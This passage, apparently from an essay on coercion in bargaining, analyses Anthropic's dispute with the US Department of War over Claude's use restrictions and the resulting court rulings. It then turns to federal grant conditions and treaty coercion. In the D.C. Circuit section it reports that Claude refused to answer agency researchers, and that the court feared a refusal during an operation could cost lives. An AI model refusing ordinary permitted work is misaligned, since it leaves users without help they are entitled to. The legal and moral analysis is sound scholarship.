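Under Wertheimer's test, this is an offer unless the department had a right to Claude on its own terms. The restrictions had been in place from the beginning, and the department asked to change them. The department could therefore expect continued supply with the restrictions, and Anthropic didn't propose anything worse. Anthropic also hadn't closed off the department's alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that there were many other suppliers, and Amodei offered to help the department switch.

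The refusal also passes the would-do-anyway test. Anthropic held to it after Hegseth had stated the consequences, even though giving in would have saved it a great deal of money. A company that only wanted better terms would probably have settled. Anthropic did gain a reputation for principle that customers and staff may value, but that benefit didn't depend on the department conceding anything. Anthropic's demand also concerned the thing it was withholding, unlike the foundation's demand that a medical model favour its politics.

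Michael made a more serious charge, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. A supplier that waits to say yes or no until soldiers depend on its product has much more power than one that states its terms in advance. The owners of the *Cenk K* used that kind of power when they withheld a substitute ship until the customer had no time to find another. But Anthropic had published its limits and couldn't switch Claude off, so a commander who ignored those limits would have broken a contract without losing the model.

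A better argument for the government starts from who should make military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer 2026), the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's board. This is a good reason for the department to buy elsewhere, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from buying Claude, since stopping them doesn't give the department control over its own decisions.

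### Retaliation or a refused term

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, suspended the government's measures on 26 March. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

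Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. To show that the government had retaliated against its speech, in breach of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, Anthropic had to prove that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same if Anthropic had said nothing. This resembles the would-do-anyway test, but Lin had to consider what the government would have done if Anthropic had refused in private, whereas a bargaining theorist would consider what it would have done with no hope of a concession.

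The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had rejected the clause without talking to the press, but Lin didn't believe it. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric in their posts, and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had earlier given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks, with the two restrictions in force, and had recorded no supply-chain concerns until the dispute became public. It kept negotiating after the designation. Other agencies later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work.

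Lin also considered whether the government had acted as a customer, because courts give it more freedom to respond to speech when it manages its own contracts than when it governs. She found that it had gone far beyond managing a contract, since it had banned Anthropic from all federal work, told private companies not to deal with it and made a public example of it. The California court said that a public example works by deterring third parties. In this case, those were presumably other AI companies and contractors. Armstrong's extorter has the same motive when he hurts one target to frighten the others.

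Lin's other grounds had less to do with speech. Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond before the ban. The statute, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as covering secret tampering, not open insistence on contract terms. The department also hadn't explained why milder measures wouldn't be enough. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

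The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. It was reviewing the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to an article on Mondaq, that Act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the risk needn't involve malice. The way Anthropic trained Claude could limit what the military did with it, even if the company never touched the model after delivery.

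The majority relied on two incidents that Lin had found unimportant. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. In Lin's account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation, but Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection.

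On speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic had spoken on a protected subject and had been harmed, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its advocacy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the same three judges had already attributed the designation to that refusal when they declined to suspend it in April. The majority also found that Anthropic had had a fair chance to contest its exclusion afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority excused the lack of earlier notice as urgent because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

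Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the 2018 Act requires the same kind of malicious intent as the other statute, so the department had used it unlawfully. She read "otherwise manipulate" as similar to the words before it, which describe sabotage and malicious additions. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggest that, under the majority's reading, a haulage company that won't send its drivers into a war zone without protection could be a supply-chain risk, and so could a cloud provider that says it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay.

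The two rulings can stand together because they concern different statutes. Lin's order still blocks Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic. The department may exclude Claude from the work contractors do for it, but under the 2018 Act contractors can generally keep using Claude for unrelated business.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

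### What a court doesn't have to decide

Both courts accept that the department may stop buying Claude, and doing so is also permissible under most of the moral tests. The courts asked narrower questions about the exclusion of contractors than the parties to a bargain would.

The D.C. Circuit found that the department was responding to a refused term. This answers the free speech complaint but doesn't show that the exclusion was a fair walk-away option, because threats in bargaining are also normally responses to a refused term. The department may have excluded Claude to protect its operations or to penalize refusal, and only the first reason passes the would-do-anyway test. The majority had to decide whether the department's fear was reasonable, which it could be even if the department mainly wanted a concession.

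Under Lin's ruling, Anthropic would have had a much weaker claim of retaliation if it had never criticised anyone and Hegseth had made the same threat in private. Its complaints about the statute and the lack of notice would remain. A private threat is no fairer a way of getting better terms than a public one, and it might work better because nobody else would know about it.

The law may also change. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of the July hearing, reports that a defence bill before Congress would bar the department from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. If the bill became law, Anthropic would have a legal right it may lack today. Someone who thinks that rights depend on law would then change the baseline. Someone who thinks the exclusion already wrongs Anthropic would keep the same baseline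 and see the bill as putting into law a right the company already has.

Neither court decided whether the two restrictions were wise. The people with the most to lose from mass surveillance weren't parties to the contract, and negotiation between a government department and a company is a poor way to decide how far a state may watch its citizens. Congress could write both restrictions into law. An "all lawful uses" clause would then exclude the uses they prohibit, and the department couldn't complain that a company had imposed them.

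### Conditions on public money

Governments also put pressure on each other. The US federal government can't order a state to pass or repeal a law, but it can attach conditions to the money it gives states. American courts have had to decide when such a condition stops being an offer and becomes coercion.

*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) concerned a law that withheld 5% of federal highway money from states that didn't set the drinking age at 21. South Dakota stood to lose less than half a percent of its budget, and the Supreme Court called this mild encouragement. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Congress wanted states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all its Medicaid money, including what it already received for existing patients, which came to more than 10% of an average state's budget. Seven of the nine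 justices held that this was compulsion. Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head", but didn't say at what point between half a percent and 10% of a state's budget encouragement becomes compulsion.

Roberts's reasoning combines Wertheimer's choice condition with a baseline. A state that stands to lose a tenth of its budget has no reasonable choice but to agree. He also distinguished conditions on how a state spends a grant from threats to take away a separate grant. If Congress had only offered new money for the new patients, a state that refused would have kept what it had. The Court's remedy had the same effect by letting states decline the expansion and keep their old funding.

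Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg disagreed about the baseline. She saw Medicaid as a single programme that Congress could have repealed and replaced with a larger one, and thought no state had a right to next year's money on last year's terms. In her view, a state that refused the new terms would lose nothing it was owed. The same disagreement arises over Zimmerman's college donor, who has given for years and now wants something in return.

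Federal politicians have since tried to use money against state AI laws. In 2025 a Senate proposal would have required states to pause their AI laws to get new broadband funds, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considers onerous and, as far as the law allows, to make states with such laws ineligible for the part of a $42 billion broadband programme that remains after building the networks, about $21 billion. He also told agencies to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that agree not to pass or enforce such laws. One of his complaints was that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers, so these conditions are also about what AI systems should do.

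The broadband money is probably too small to compel any state under the *NFIB* standard. The $21 billion is a one-time sum divided among all the states, and it is less than 1% of what they spend in a year. A state could have better objections under *Dole*, which requires Congress to state a condition clearly in advance and to relate it to the purpose of the grant. Congress did not mention AI laws when it created the broadband programme in 2021. The administration argues that AI services need fast networks and that conflicting state laws would hold those services back. The connection is distant, because a village needs broadband regardless of its state's policy on algorithmic discrimination.

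Suppose a state and the federal government use the Nash formula to divide 100 points over an AI law, and each gets 20 if they don't agree. If the state would also lose a grant worth 4 points by not agreeing, its share falls from 50 to 48. If the grant is worth 40, its share falls to 30. A court that allows the first grant condition but forbids the second still lets the federal government use limited amounts of money to get better terms.

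### Pressure between states

No court has general power over bargains between countries, but under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. Under this rule, Hobbes's weaker prince, who accepts a bad peace out of fear, would no longer always have to keep it.

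The baseline is moralized, because only unlawful force counts. A country that invades its neighbour, loses and signs a peace treaty can't escape the treaty by claiming it was coerced. The rule is also narrow. At the conference that drafted the Convention, nineteen countries, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Western governments feared that this would put too many treaties in doubt. The conference compromised on a separate declaration that condemns such pressure but doesn't void treaties.

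Suppose two countries sign a treaty on a shared AI. If one signed because the other threatened to bomb its data centres, the treaty is void unless the bombing would have been lawful, for instance in self-defence. If it signed because the other withheld chips, the treaty is valid. Threats of cyber sabotage are harder to classify. Many governments judge a cyberattack by its effects, so destroying a data centre remotely could count as force, but corrupting a training run might not. The validity of a treaty reached under the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could therefore depend on which kind of sabotage the parties feared.

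The European Union goes further in its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It defines economic coercion as a non-EU country applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The measure must also interfere with the "legitimate sovereign choices" of the EU or the member state. The first half of the definition is close to Lamond's account, because it depends on why the other country acts. A US tariff meant to protect American steelworkers isn't coercion in this sense, but it would be if the US would lift it only when the EU weakened its AI Act. The second half requires a moral judgement, because EU officials must consider whether the other country has a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter.

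The European Commission investigates, and the member states decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists. The EU must then try to negotiate an end to it. If that fails, it may respond in proportion to the harm with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts or restrictions on intellectual property rights.

American threats over digital rules seem to fit the definition of economic coercion in the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument. In August 2025 Trump said that countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory would face new tariffs and limits on their access to American chips unless they removed them. In December his trade office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept enforcing such rules, and the companies it named included Mistral, the leading French AI developer. The EU didn't invoke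 the instrument in response to either threat, and didn't use it against anyone in the instrument's first two years.

Washington could respond that the EU applied pressure first. European rules apply to American companies that sell in Europe, with maximum fines based on worldwide revenue, and some of those companies change their models everywhere to avoid making a separate European version. The EU replies that it only sets conditions for entering its own market, as any country may. Under Wertheimer's test, that is a good reply if the rules treat foreign and European companies alike, which the Americans dispute.

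The instrument affects a bargain even if the EU never uses it, because Washington gains less from a threat that the EU can answer with one of its own. This works only if Washington believes the EU would carry out its response. European companies rent much of their computing power from American cloud providers and have few substitutes for American chips, so restricting American services could harm the EU as much as the tariff it was answering.
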